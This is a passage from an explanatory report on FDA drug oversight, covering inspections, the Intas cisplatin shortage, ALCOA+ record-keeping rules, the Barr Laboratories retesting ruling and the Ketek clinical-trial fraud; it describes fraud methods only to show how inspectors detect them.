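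The agency can also rely on inspection reports from trusted foreign regulators, demand records from the factory, or hold a remote evaluation. It calls these alternative tools. The 2026 revision puts more emphasis on risk-based decisions and clarifies when these tools can replace a visit, according to RAPS's *FDA revises compliance guide on pre-approval inspections*.

This is a sensible way to use scarce inspectors, but it puts a lot of trust in earlier inspections. By 2004 Able had a long inspection history, which would have seemed like a reason not to inspect it again. Asking for records is also a poor substitute for a visit when the worry is fraud, since the company decides what to send. The FDA lists doubts about the accuracy of data as a separate reason to inspect, but Able's applications would have looked fine to a reviewer.

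### After a Form 483

A Form 483 is not the agency's final judgment, and the company may dispute it or promise corrections. The inspection team reports its concerns within two business days of finishing, and within 20 business days the FDA's inspection office recommends either approving the application or withholding approval. Reasons to withhold include misrepresented data, unexplained failure to report bad results, and delaying or refusing the inspection.

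The drug centre then reviews the findings and the company's reply, and makes the final recommendation on the factory. If the reply arrives early enough and solves the problem, the centre can still withdraw an earlier recommendation to withhold approval. Otherwise the application waits for the next round of review, and the FDA may return to the factory to confirm the corrections. The FDA does not usually send a warning letter to a factory that sells nothing in the United States yet.

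The main consequence for the company is delay. That can be very expensive for a first filer, but the company keeps its application and can try again.

### Announced and unannounced visits

Most domestic inspections are unannounced. Foreign plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice, according to *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), a note from the law firm Cooley. The FDA's Ivy Sweeney explains in *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (2025) that the notice allows time to arrange visas, travel and site access, and to make sure the right people and records are there when inspectors arrive.

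Advance notice also lets drugmakers correct mistakes before inspectors see them, as the GAO pointed out in December 2019 (Claims Journal, 2019). The GAO also criticized the FDA for relying on translators supplied by the plants under inspection, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Official Highlights Foreign Drug Manufacturing Oversight Challenges Faced by FDA*. If an inspector asks a technician about a missing record, the company's interpreter may not relay the answer accurately.

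In 2014 the FDA started a pilot of unannounced inspections in India. Early ones included a Sun Pharma plant at Halol and a Dr Reddy's plant at Visakhapatnam, according to *FDA increases Number of unannounced Inspections*. Eban, who investigated Ranbaxy, wrote in a later book that the share of Indian inspections with the most serious result rose by almost 60% during the pilot. The increase suggests that advance notice had let plants hide many problems, though the FDA may also have been choosing more suspicious plants. The agency paused the pilot in 2015 and restarted it in 2021 with money from Congress, according to Big Law Reporter's *FDA plans more surprise checks at overseas plants*.

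Inspections under the new pilot began in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 the FDA had made 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). In January 2022 GAO had urged the agency to decide beforehand what information it would need to judge whether unannounced inspections worked better, a question the first pilot had left open.

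On 6 May 2025 the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to foreign plants generally. Its commissioner, Martin Makary, called the old practice of warning foreign plants in advance a "double standard". The agency also said it would clarify its rules so that inspectors refuse hotel rooms and transport from the companies they inspect. It reported finding serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though the foreign plants had been warned. The gap is weak evidence about the effect of notice, because foreign and domestic plants differ in many other ways.

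Pre-approval inspections are harder to conduct unannounced because inspectors sometimes need to watch the factory make the new drug, and a plant can't start a production run on demand. For brand-name applications, the FDA aims to give at least 60 days' notice when it needs to see production, though it reserves the right to come at any time. It could check the records unannounced and return later for the production run, but that would require two trips.

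The Able case shows that surprise alone is not enough. Inspectors could drive to its laboratory, but the fraud still lasted for years because they read the wrong records. Surprise inspections and electronic records work well together. A company with twelve weeks' notice has plenty of time to tidy its files, but it will find it much harder to hide the changes if the software logs each deletion.

### Too few inspectors

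Unannounced foreign inspections require investigators who are willing to travel, and the FDA has trouble keeping them. In November 2021, eight of the 20 positions in its specialist foreign inspection group were vacant. In June 2024, the FDA had 51 vacancies among its drug manufacturing investigators, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA's inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. GAO reported that investigators were leaving because of travel, pay, training, workload and strain on their private lives, and that many of those who remained were inexperienced. In May 2025, unnamed officials said that recent staff cuts had made it harder for inspection teams to keep up, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025).

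Inspections have been recovering since the pandemic. Routine and for-cause inspections of drug quality rose from 522 in fiscal 2022 to 972 in fiscal 2024, according to RAPS, compared with over 1,300 in fiscal 2019, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*. The FDA's catalogue lists 4,619 manufacturing sites, so at the 2024 rate an average site would go nearly five years between inspections. Sweeney has acknowledged that the agency has not managed to inspect plants every two years, because it concentrates on the riskier ones, RAPS reported.

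An official said the FDA made more unannounced drug inspections in India and China in 2026 than the year before (RAPS, *FDA unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*). But the agency has not solved the staffing problem. In August, two senior officials wrote in FDA (2026) that growing demands for travel can limit how many inspections the agency completes in a year. They described a new council to coordinate inspections across the agency and promised more training and better careers for investigators.

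### Intas and the cisplatin shortage

Even a well-staffed inspection can leave the FDA with a bad choice. In late 2022 its inspectors visited an Intas Pharmaceuticals plant near Ahmedabad, India, and found plastic bags full of shredded and torn records, some of them in a truck. A laboratory worker had torn up slips from the weighing scales and poured acid on them. Such slips would have exposed Able's false sample weights, so it is reasonable to suspect that staff at the plant were hiding something, although the destruction makes it hard to know what.

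The plant also made about half of the cisplatin used in the United States. Cisplatin is an old, cheap drug that treats testicular, ovarian, lung and other cancers, and it helps cure some patients. Intas stopped production after the inspection, and by February 2023 the country had a shortage. Other manufacturers could not quickly replace the lost supply. Some hospitals rationed the drug, and doctors had to decide which patients would get it and which would get a substitute or wait.

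The FDA had not ordered the shutdown, but it had to respond to the resulting shortage. It allowed temporary imports of cisplatin from Qilu, a Chinese manufacturer whose version it had not approved, and worked with Intas to restart production. The shortage ended in mid-2024.

Ignoring the shredded records would have been indefensible. Cisplatin goes directly into the vein, and too strong a dose can damage the kidneys, so patients need to trust the test results. But a patient with a curable cancer may be better off with cisplatin from a plant whose records are in doubt than with no cisplatin at all. The better compromise is to let such a plant keep shipping while an outside laboratory tests each batch. This reduces the risk but can't restore the missing records, and the FDA must check that the testing happens.

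FDA's *Ensuring Quality and Access* (2026) describes the agency's task with generics as balancing lower risk against access to medicines. This balance is much easier to strike before approval. No patients depend on the pending product yet, so the FDA can withhold approval over a bag of shredded records without causing a shortage. Once a plant supplies half the country, both the company and the agency know that acting on the same finding can cause one.

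## ALCOA+ and the rules for trustworthy records

An inspector could have checked the laboratory's reported results against the weighing slips that the Intas worker destroyed. Regulators use the acronym ALCOA+ for the qualities that make a record useful for such a check. The letters stand for attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate, and the plus sign stands for complete, consistent, enduring and available.

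### From a crowded slide to ten terms

Stan Woollen coined ALCOA at the FDA in the early 1990s. Woollen (2010), in *Data Quality and the Origin of ALCOA*, recalls that his boss had retired early and left him as the agency's spokesman on inspections of research laboratories and clinical trials. He had spent 15 years as an investigator with little experience of public speaking, so he made up acronyms to help him remember his points. This one was easy because it was also the name of an aluminium company. When he ran out of space on a slide, he wrote only "ALCOA", and someone in the audience later asked what the government jargon meant.

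Woollen took no credit for the ideas behind ALCOA. The FDA's 1978 rules for laboratory studies that don't involve human subjects already required staff to record data "directly, promptly, and legibly in ink", to sign and date each entry, and to keep the original entry visible when they changed it.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) added the four "plus" terms in 2010, in a paper on electronic data in clinical trials. Companies complained that the original five were enough. In 2023 EMA added a tenth term, traceable, and some people now call the full set ALCOA++. The companies' complaint has some merit, since Woollen's "attributable" already meant that data could be traced to their source. The FDA still uses the five-letter version, although its *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) also defines data integrity in terms of completeness and consistency.

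Some of the breaches below come from FDA warning letters summarised by Alston & Bird (2018), and the rest are illustrations.

| Term | Meaning | A breach |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The record identifies who did the work and who changed the entry | Three chemists share one login |
| Legible | People can read the entry, even after a correction | A technician covers a failing result with correction fluid |
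| Contemporaneous | Staff record the work as they do it | A chemist writes weights on scrap paper and copies them into the notebook on Friday |
| Original | The laboratory keeps the first recording or a true copy | It keeps a printout and deletes the electronic file |
| Accurate | The entry is true | A batch record includes a step that nobody carried out |
| Complete | The record includes every test, with failures and repeats | The laboratory leaves out a failing run |
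| Consistent | Dates and sequences fit together | The test has an earlier time than the preparation of the sample |
| Enduring | The record lasts as long as the rules require | An instrument overwrites its files every month |
| Available | Inspectors can get the record and read it | Only a computer that the company threw away could open the files |
| Traceable | People can follow a figure back to the raw data through every change | A concentration differs between two reports and nobody can explain why |

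### One tablet test

Take an invented batch of tablets that should each contain 100 mg of a drug. The specification allows 90% to 110% of that dose. A chemist grinds 20 tablets, weighs out 250.0 mg of the powder, which is the average weight of one tablet, and dissolves it in a litre of liquid. The chemist then runs this solution through the instrument, along with a reference solution that contains exactly 0.1 mg of the drug per millilitre. The reference gives a peak with an area of 2,000 units and the sample gives 1,780, so the result is

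(1,780 / 2,000) × (250.0 / weight of powder in mg) × 100 = 89.0%

This is just below the limit. The supervisor and the chemist look for a mistake and find none, so two other chemists each retest the same powder and get 91.0%. The table lists what an honest record of this contains and how a dishonest chemist might have changed it. Part 211 is the FDA's set of manufacturing rules for finished drugs, and Part 11 covers electronic records.

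| Part of the record | Honest version | Dishonest version | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw file | The detector's signal for the whole run | The chemist deletes it and runs a stronger solution | A gap in the sequence of runs; Part 211 requires complete data from all tests |
| Powder weight | 250.0 mg on the balance's printed slip | The chemist enters 245.0 mg, which raises the result to 90.8% | The slip, which Part 211 requires the laboratory to keep |
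| Metadata | Date, time, instrument and batch number | The chemist sets the clock back to make a late test look punctual | The system log and the times on other records; Part 211 requires staff to document work as they do it |
| User login | The chemist's own account | The chemist borrows a colleague's account | Attendance records; Part 11 requires controls on passwords |
| Audit trail | A log of each run, change and deletion | The chemist switches it off first | A gap in the log, or an entry for the switch-off; Part 11 requires a secure audit trail |
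| Integration settings | The baseline under the peak follows the written method | The chemist lowers the baseline, so the area becomes 1,810 and the result 90.5% | Both versions in the audit trail; Part 211 requires the laboratory to keep each result |
| Repeats | Two retests, with the reason for them | The chemist first runs the sample as a "test injection" and makes it official only if it passes | The extra run in the instrument's files; the FDA prohibits this use of real samples |
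| Reported figure | 89.0%, 91.0% and 91.0%, with the investigation | The chemist reports only 91.0% | A second person's review of the original data, which Part 211 requires |

Metadata are the details that give a figure its meaning. The FDA's example is the number 23, which is meaningless without a unit such as milligrams. The agency also distinguishes static records, such as a printout, from dynamic ones, such as a chromatography file in which a user can move the baseline and recalculate the peak. A printout of a dynamic file doesn't count as a true copy, because a reviewer can't use it to test whether a different baseline would have changed the result. Inspectors at Able Laboratories had read printouts and missed the fraud there.

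The FDA compares reviewing an audit trail to looking at the crossings-out on a paper record. It wants the people who review a result to check the changes to the underlying data at the same time. It also recommends that the system administrator, who can alter files and settings, be independent of those responsible for the data. Without that separation, a chemist who gets a failing result may be able to switch off the audit trail.

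Reliable records also depend on how the laboratory sets up its software. A laboratory can have a program with an audit trail and still be unable to reconstruct what its chemists did. *Analytical Data Integrity*, a training presentation by the FDA scientist Scheibner, gives an example in which someone recalculated a set of results and saved over the old table four times. The original calculation was lost, and the software never asked for a reason or a signature, though it could have been set to require a new file name each time. In another example, there were seven failed login attempts within an hour, and the software could have alerted managers if anyone had configured it to.

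### Barr Laboratories and the failing result

The laboratory in the example still has to decide what to do with results of 89%, 91% and 91%. An expert witness used the same three numbers in the court case that shaped the FDA's approach to failing tests.

Barr Laboratories was a generic drugmaker with factories in New Jersey and New York. FDA inspectors criticised its testing in 1989 and 1991, and in 1992 they listed 122 criticisms, many of them repeats. The government sued that June. In *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc*, Judge Alfred Wolin of the US District Court for the District of New Jersey likened the parties to "a humorless warden and his uncooperative prisoner". He ruled in 1993, after hearing testimony that filled more than 2,300 pages.

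The government argued that a batch fails whenever a single result falls outside the specification, while Barr argued that it fails only after further tests confirm the result. Wolin rejected the government's definition because a result caused by a laboratory mistake is not evidence about the tablets. But he also found that Barr could not assume a mistake just because a later test had passed.

Under the ruling, the chemist must report the failing result to a supervisor before any retest. They check the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, and write down each step. If they find an error, the laboratory can discard the result and repeat the test. If they find nothing, which Wolin accepted would sometimes happen, the laboratory can retest the same sample more extensively, but the first result still counts. If the fault lies in manufacturing, such as too short a mixing time, the failing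 result is genuine and retesting will not improve the batch. The laboratory must also decide beforehand when testing will stop, and reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory then. In most cases it may take a fresh sample only if it has evidence that the original was unrepresentative.

Barr had a fixed rule for chemical tests. If the investigation was inconclusive, two more chemists retested the sample, and Barr released the batch if both results passed and the average of all three was within the limits. With a minimum of 90, Barr would have released a batch with results of 89, 91 and 91, because they average 90.3. Wolin rejected the rule because the right amount of retesting depends on the product's history and the other results for the batch. He also distrusted averages, which can hide failures. Another witness gave the example of 89, 89 and 92, which average exactly 90 although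 two of the three tests failed.

Wolin did not set a number of retests. David Mulligan, an FDA inspector, testified that passing three tests out of four, or five out of six, would not overcome a failing result, but that seven out of eight possibly would. A rough calculation supports his testimony. Suppose the limit is 90%, one result is 89%, and all the others are 91%. After three tests, the 95% confidence interval for the batch's true strength runs from 87.5% to 93.2%. After six it runs from 89.8% to 91.5%, and after eight from 90.2% to 91.3%. Only the last interval lies entirely above the limit.

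Without a limit on retesting, a laboratory can get almost any borderline batch through by repeating the test until it passes, a practice known as testing into compliance. If the minimum strength is 90%, the true strength is 89%, and the test's results vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a single test has about a 16% chance of passing. A chemist who can run the test up to five times and report only a pass has a 58% chance of getting one, and with ten attempts the chance is 82%.

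A district court's ruling does not bind other courts, but the FDA made this one part of its national practice. According to the Pink Sheet's *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*, the agency sent a summary to its district offices and used the ruling to revise its guide to laboratory inspections. In its 2018 guidance, the FDA prohibits testing aimed at getting a particular result. Even when a laboratory has good reason to reject a result, it must keep the result and the investigation in the batch record for the company's quality unit.

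An article in BioPharm International blames the court's "peculiar" conclusions and the FDA's response for turning a minor quality control problem into a major one. Wolin's treatment of outliers is open to this criticism. He banned statistical outlier tests for chemical measurements because the United States Pharmacopeia, the official book of drug standards, did not mention using them that way, although some experts had supported their use. But Barr's problem was not minor. An employee testified that the company used to throw away initial failing results from microbiology tests without evaluating them. Requiring a company to look for a mistake before assuming one seems reasonable, and an investigation costs far less than a recall.

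### Law and guidance at the end of 2026

Two sets of binding American rules govern most of the tablet test. Part 211 requires companies to keep the data and have a second person review it. Part 11, which the FDA issued in 1997, sets the conditions under which electronic records and signatures can replace paper ones. It requires companies to limit access to authorised people, give each person a unique electronic signature, and keep a time-stamped audit trail that preserves earlier entries. Their systems must also be able to produce complete copies that inspectors can read.

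In 2003 the FDA said it would use discretion in enforcing some of Part 11, including the audit trail clause, while it re-examined the rule. Fifteen years later it still described the re-examination as pending. This weakens Part 11 less than it otherwise would, because a laboratory that loses its failing results also breaks Part 211.

Most of the other documents are guidance. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation that a company can meet in another way, but many of the recommendations explain how to comply with a binding rule. Unger notes in *FDA's New Data Integrity Guidance* that the FDA had enforced data integrity since the early 2000s but was late to publish guidance on it. Britain finished its version nine months before the FDA did.

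| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 (1997) | Binding US regulation, in force |
| FDA data integrity guidance for drug manufacturing (2018) | Final, not binding |
| FDA guidance on data integrity in bioequivalence studies (2024) | Draft as of April 2026 |
| UK medicines regulator's data integrity guidance (2018) | Final |
| World Health Organization guideline (2021) | Final; revises a more detailed 2016 text |
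| Guidance from PIC/S, an international network of drug inspectorates (2021) | Final; uses ALCOA+ |
| EMA guideline on computerised systems in clinical trials (2023) | Final; adds "traceable" |
| ICH E6(R3), an international standard for clinical trials | Final; the FDA published it as guidance in September 2025 |
| EU manufacturing guide, Chapter 4 on documentation and Annex 11 on computer systems | 2011 versions apply; revised drafts published in July 2025 |
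| EU manufacturing guide, Annex 22 on artificial intelligence | First draft published in July 2025; not yet in force |

Under ICH E6(R3), clinical investigators should keep complete source records that meet the five original ALCOA terms, and the people running a trial should put the most effort into protecting the data that matter most to patients' safety and the trial's results.

The European drafts go furthest. Chapter 4 grew from nine pages to 17, according to *EMA: Chapter 4 - new Requirements for GMP Documentation?* (2025). Pharma IT, a consultancy, reports that the draft lists all ten terms and applies them to paper and electronic records. The consultation closed in October 2025, and *European GMP Regulations* (Paris, 2026) reports that Annex 11 alone drew about 2,900 comments. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) sets a target of sending final texts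 of all three documents to the European Commission by the end of 2026. The agency expected to publish Annex 22 in early 2027, according to its *Final Minutes* (2026) from a June meeting.

The draft Annex 22 covers AI models that directly affect patients' safety, product quality or data integrity. For these uses it allows only models that stay fixed after training and always give the same output for the same input, which rules out large language models. Many commenters wanted the rule to depend on the risk of each use instead. EMA held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July 2026 and said it was still considering the responses (EMA, 2026).

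In *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, 4 November), compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari explains how the annex, then still a draft, treats human reviewers. A company may test a model less thoroughly if a person uses its output to make the decision, but it then has to train that person, monitor how consistently they perform and keep records of the process. Bhandari thinks most companies will find managing reviewers harder than testing the model, because they have more practice at testing software than at testing people.

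### Complete records that are false

A chemist could make the batch in the example pass without altering any record by adding a little pure drug to the beaker. The weighing slip, login, raw file and audit trail would all be genuine, and the reported figure would follow from them. This violates ALCOA+ because the record would be inaccurate, but nobody could discover it by reading the record. Vitarine's bioequivalence studies in the 1980s had the same weakness because the laboratory correctly measured blood from volunteers who had taken the wrong drug.

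To find such fraud, someone has to look beyond the file, at stock records, retained samples or other studies. Ren describes two skin absorption studies, from different companies' applications, that the same laboratory had analysed. Curves for different donors were nearly identical across the two studies, and a reviewer with only one of the applications could not have found those matches.

Honest records can hide errors in the same way. Bhandari advised a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing problems, with staff approving each rating. Each rating looked plausible, but when Bhandari and the client compared several months of them, they found that none of the problems at one packaging site had been rated high-risk. The developers had trained the tool on data from a sterile manufacturing site, so it associated words such as "sterile" with high risk, and it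 did not find those words at the packaging site.

A written procedure can also permit bias. In one of Scheibner's illustrations, a laboratory checks the precision of its method by measuring a control sample six times. The readings are 105, 107, 109, 135, 106 and 106. A percentage calculated from them has a spread of 25.5%, which is too high to pass. The laboratory drops the 135 as an outlier, the spread falls to 10.9%, and the method passes. Some laboratories' procedures let them exclude a set number of outliers, so the chemist may have followed the rules and documented everything. But unless someone made a mistake with that sample, the variation was real, and the method is less precise than the laboratory claims.

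Critics therefore have reason to complain that the rules reward paperwork. An inspector can spot an undated page in seconds but might need weeks to find a spiked sample, so a careless laboratory can look worse than a dishonest one with tidy files. Alston & Bird noted an increase in warning letters over data integrity after 2014, which may mainly show that inspectors had started to look for such problems. The increase does not show that the drugs were getting worse or that the rules were making them better. Each new term also adds costs for software, training and checks, which presumably burden small laboratories most.

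The FDA replies that companies can choose their controls according to the risk to patients. For example, they have to review changes to test data before releasing a batch, but can check logs of an instrument's operating status less often. The agency also puts the responsibility on senior managers, who should encourage staff to report problems. It requires companies to formally investigate any tip about falsified manufacturing records, whoever it came from, and a tip might be the only way to learn about the beaker.

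This answers the complaint about cost better than the complaint about false records, because a dishonest manager can easily sign a policy on culture. The stronger argument for the record rules is that they remove the easiest kinds of fraud. One person can change a baseline alone in seconds. To spike a sample, a chemist needs spare drug and some idea of how much to add, and has to do it again for every later test of that batch, including tests of samples the company keeps for years.

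## The Ketek trial and inspections of clinical sites

The records of a large clinical trial are spread over hundreds of doctors' offices, and inspectors can't visit them all. The sponsor has to notice when a doctor is making up data, and the FDA has to choose a few offices to check. In a trial of the antibiotic Ketek (telithromycin), the sponsor's monitors noticed problems at the office of a doctor who was making up data, and the FDA chose that office to inspect. The agency's outside advisers still voted on the drug without hearing about the problems, and the FDA approved it in 2004.

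### A safety study in one winter

Aventis, a drugmaker that later became part of Sanofi-Aventis, applied to sell Ketek in March 2000. One of the roughly 3,000 patients in its first trials had developed severe liver damage. David Ross, who led the FDA's safety review of the drug, explained in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Adequacy of FDA to Assure the Safety of the Nation's Drug Supply* (2007) why a single case worried him. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of including at least one case (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). The true rate for Ketek might therefore have been as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, ten million prescriptions a year would mean 10,000 cases of severe liver damage. In April 2001 a committee of outside advisers asked for a large safety study before approval.

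Aventis ran that study, known as Study 3014, over the following winter. In about three months, some 1,800 doctors enrolled about 24,000 patients with bronchitis, sinusitis or pneumonia, who took either Ketek or another antibiotic. Aventis hired PPD, a CRO, to monitor the doctors. A private company, Copernicus, served as the institutional review board, the committee that protects people in a trial.

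Aventis paid doctors $400 for each patient they enrolled. The doctor phoned an automated system, which assigned the patient a drug and triggered the payment from the accounts department. Anne Kirkman-Campbell, a doctor in Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled 407 patients, about 1% of the town's adults, for payments worth $162,800. The protocol recommended no more than 50 patients per site, and another site in Gadsden enrolled 12.

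Most of her patients were real people. In the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Ketek Clinical Study Fraud* (2008), Paul Chew, head of US research at Sanofi-Aventis, testified that he believed she had invented only one patient entirely, but that many of the others did not know they were in a trial. Robert West, the FDA agent who investigated her, said she had also enrolled drug company sales representatives, who let her use their names so they would not lose her business. Douglas Loveland, another FDA agent, pointed out that the fraud was harder to detect because it used real people with real medical files.

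### What the monitors noticed

In January 2002 Aventis sent an auditor to Gadsden. He expected about 100 patients but found more than 300. He spent two days on their consent forms and reviewed little of the medical data. He asked for closer monitoring, but enrolment in the whole trial ended within two weeks.

Ann Marie Cisneros, a monitor from PPD, visited the site in February. Every consent form she reviewed had a discrepancy. Kirkman-Campbell had sometimes enrolled more than 30 patients in a day and had enrolled some when her office was closed. None of the 400 patients had dropped out, and according to the subcommittee's chairman, Bart Stupak, the first 300 had reported no side effects. PPD also suspected that the site had divided single blood samples and labelled the parts as coming from different patients.

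PPD presented its concerns to Aventis in a conference call on 4 March. This is how Aventis dealt with them, according to the testimony of Loveland and Chew:

| Warning sign | Aventis's response |
|---|---|
| Enrolment calls 50 to 70 seconds apart | Accepted that she saw patients first and enrolled them in batches in her free time |
| Blood results that looked too alike | Had a statistician compare them with another site's; the result was inconclusive |
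| Errors throughout the consent forms | Retrained her and put explanatory memos in the file |
| A signature that looked forged | Lost track of it, according to Loveland |

Loveland said that Aventis could answer each allegation individually, but that the answers made little sense together. He particularly disliked Aventis's use of a statistician. "When you get into a traffic accident, you call a traffic cop," he said. He said Aventis had instead called a mathematician who did not know what fraud looked like.

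Comparing blood results was reasonable, but an inconclusive comparison is poor evidence of honesty. Asking some patients whether they had taken the drug would have been a better check. Chew said the sponsor did not talk to patients. Cisneros says she offered Copernicus the patients' names and phone numbers when she called to report her fears for their safety.

Copernicus did not act on her call. Its chief executive, Sharon Hill Price, testified that an employee wrote a note of the call but never passed it on, and that the company did not open the note until January 2008. Cisneros remembers speaking to the company's president, but Price denies this. Three months after the site closed, Copernicus received 83 memos about protocol violations there, but its policy at the time was not to review such memos.

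PPD did not tell the FDA either. Its chief executive, Fred Eshelman, said the contract left communication with regulators to Aventis, and that the two companies disagreed about whether the problems amounted to fraud. Aventis reported two other investigators, who had refused to cooperate, but not Kirkman-Campbell. Its study director told Loveland that the data would go to the FDA unless there was reasonable proof of fraud. Loveland thought this was the wrong test, because the FDA does not want sloppy data either. Aventis submitted the study on 23 July 2002, including the data from Kirkman-Campbell's patients.

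### How the FDA inspects a clinical site

The FDA uncovered the fraud through its bioresearch monitoring programme (BIMO), under which it inspects clinical investigators, sponsors, CROs, institutional review boards, and laboratories that run animal or bioequivalence studies. Pre-approval inspections of factories are separate.

When an application is pending, FDA staff choose a few clinical sites to inspect based on risk. They look for sites that enrolled many patients, strongly influenced the result or reported something unusual, and for investigators with complaints against them or earlier violations. Kirkman-Campbell's site, which enrolled 407 patients, was an obvious choice.

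At the site, the inspector compares the data the sponsor submitted with the source documents, which include hospital charts, laboratory reports, consent forms and records of the drug supply. If a patient was enrolled as having bronchitis, the chart should contain that diagnosis, and the patient should have signed the consent form before taking the first dose. If the patient came back with jaundice, the submitted data should list it as an adverse event. In a safety study, omitting such an event can matter more than an error in the patient's age or weight.

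Source documents are less useful when the doctor who wrote the chart is committing the fraud. If she recorded bronchitis in a healthy patient's chart, the chart and the submitted data would agree. The inspector then has to look for implausible patterns, or talk to patients and staff.

The FDA classifies each inspection in one of three ways. "No action indicated" means the inspector found nothing objectionable, or only problems too minor to matter. "Voluntary action indicated" means the inspector found problems that the agency will leave the site to correct. "Official action indicated" means the violations are serious enough for the FDA to act, for example by sending a warning letter, rejecting the site's data or starting to disqualify the investigator.

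The FDA can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately broke trial rules or submitted false information. A disqualified investigator may not receive experimental drugs. The agency first sends a notice of the violations, gives the investigator a chance to explain, and offers a hearing if it rejects the explanation. Disqualification does not require a criminal conviction, as mandatory debarment does, so the FDA can act sooner. It may later reinstate investigators who adequately assure it that they will follow the rules.

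An FDA inspector spent nine days at Kirkman-Campbell's office in October 2002 and later told congressional staff that it was the worst site she had seen in 25 years. West opened a criminal investigation that October, and Kirkman-Campbell pleaded guilty. On 24 March 2004 a court sentenced her to 57 months in prison, fined her $557,251 and ordered her to pay Aventis $925,774, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PPD knew about Ketek clinical trial fraud* (2007).

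The FDA was slow to bar her from future trials. In February 2008 she was in prison but still not debarred, almost a year after the agency had started the process. Republican staff on the House committee found that the FDA took an average of 38 months after a conviction to begin debarment. The delay matters to other sponsors because CROs screen doctors against the FDA's lists. Eshelman said PPD did this and also checked each doctor's medical licence and CV.

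### The advisory committee and the approval

The FDA inspected eight sites in Study 3014 instead of the usual one or two. Ross testified that all eight had major problems. Aventis's own auditors had visited ten of the sites with the most patients and found significant problems at all ten. Chew replied that these were the sites where one would expect trouble. That is true, but they also supplied a disproportionate share of the data.

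In January 2003 the FDA took the study to its advisory committee. Ross says his supervisors told reviewers beforehand that the committee would not hear about the fraud, and that he would have lost his job if he had raised it. Aventis did not mention the problems either, according to Senator Charles Grassley, who ran a separate investigation. The committee voted for approval.

The FDA had an open criminal case by then and might have been reluctant to discuss it at a public meeting, but it could have postponed the meeting or left out the study. The committee had asked for Study 3014 because it was worried about patients' livers, and the FDA let it be reassured by data that the agency had reason to doubt.

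To find out whether the fraud went further, West proposed in July 2003 inspecting every site with more than 100 patients, about 70 in all. FDA's drug centre did not take up the proposal, and West heard that the centre lacked the staff and money. One of the centre's directors told Grassley's staff that further investigation was up to the criminal investigators. The head of the clinical inspections division said that eight inspections were already far more than usual, and that investigating drug companies was a "losing game".

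Her division eventually concluded that none of the study's data were reliable. The FDA approved Ketek on 1 April 2004, about a week after that conclusion and eight days after Kirkman-Campbell was sentenced.

In its defence, the FDA says it did not rely on Study 3014. John Jenkins, director of its Office of New Drugs, said so at a press conference in February 2007, according to Ross. Chew listed the other evidence, which included 14 clinical trials and the experience of about four million patients, mostly abroad. Jenkins also signed *Ketek* (Soreth, Cox and colleagues, 2007), the agency's reply to its critics in the New England Journal of Medicine. Four of the letter's five signatories were among the six managers Ross had blamed by name at the February hearing.

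Ross disputed the defence, quoting a March 2006 email in which Jenkins's deputy wrote that staff "did not completely ignore the data from the 3014 study" and had used it to look for patterns of side effects. The FDA also cited the study in a public health advisory about Ketek and the liver. In a Senate Finance Committee letter (2006), Senator Grassley called it "completely mystifying" that the agency's website still referred to a fraudulent trial.

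Even if the FDA is right, its position is weak because, without Study 3014, it had to answer the committee's question about liver damage largely from foreign reports of side effects. Doctors report perhaps one serious side effect in ten, and nobody knows exactly how many patients took the drug or what other illnesses they had. FDA staff could not name another new antibiotic whose safety the agency had judged mainly on such reports.

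### After the approval

The FDA received its first reports of fatal liver failure in patients on Ketek in February 2005, according to Ross. In January 2006 a medical journal described three cases of liver damage in North Carolina. That May, the agency's drug safety office counted 23 reports of acute liver failure per ten million prescriptions. The rate was 58 for Trovan, an antibiotic that had largely left the market because of liver failure, and 6.6 for the next riskiest drug in the comparison. If doctors reported only a tenth of the cases, the true rate for Ketek was about one in 43,000 prescriptions. This is far below the one in 1,000 that Ross had feared, but it is a high risk for treating a sinus infection that would probably clear up by itself.

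On 12 February 2007, the day before Ross testified, the FDA withdrew its approval of Ketek for sinusitis and bronchitis. It left pneumonia as the only approved use and added its strongest warning to the label.

The FDA did not open a criminal investigation of Aventis until March 2006, after Kirkman-Campbell told West from prison that the company had known. Loveland concluded that Aventis should have known, but that he could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that it did. The federal prosecutor, however, declined the case because the FDA, in defending its approval of the drug, had said that it did not rely on the study, which made a conviction for submitting it highly unlikely. Loveland said that he would have liked to use a misdemeanour law on false reports that does not require proof of intent, but it covered only medical devices. In October 2007 the FDA sent the company a warning letter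 for poor monitoring and for failing to investigate the allegations properly.

Cisneros told Congress, "I knew it, PPD knew it, and Aventis knew it." According to the trade magazine MM&M, Sanofi-Aventis said it was "unaware at the time" that the deviations at the site reflected fraud. Chew maintained that Aventis had submitted the study in good faith, believing it had dealt with the problems, but he conceded that it should have called the FDA. The company now caps enrolment at each site until it has checked the early data, and sends monitors soon after the first patients enrol. These changes are sensible because most monitoring visits in Study 3014 came after the patients had finished treatment, when a monitor could correct a form but could no longer find out whether a patient had been ill.

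Ross blamed pressure on FDA managers to approve drugs quickly, which he said they pass down to reviewers. He called this a "culture of approval" in an interview quoted in *Ketek*, an account of the case by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

### How many sites the FDA sees and what readers learn

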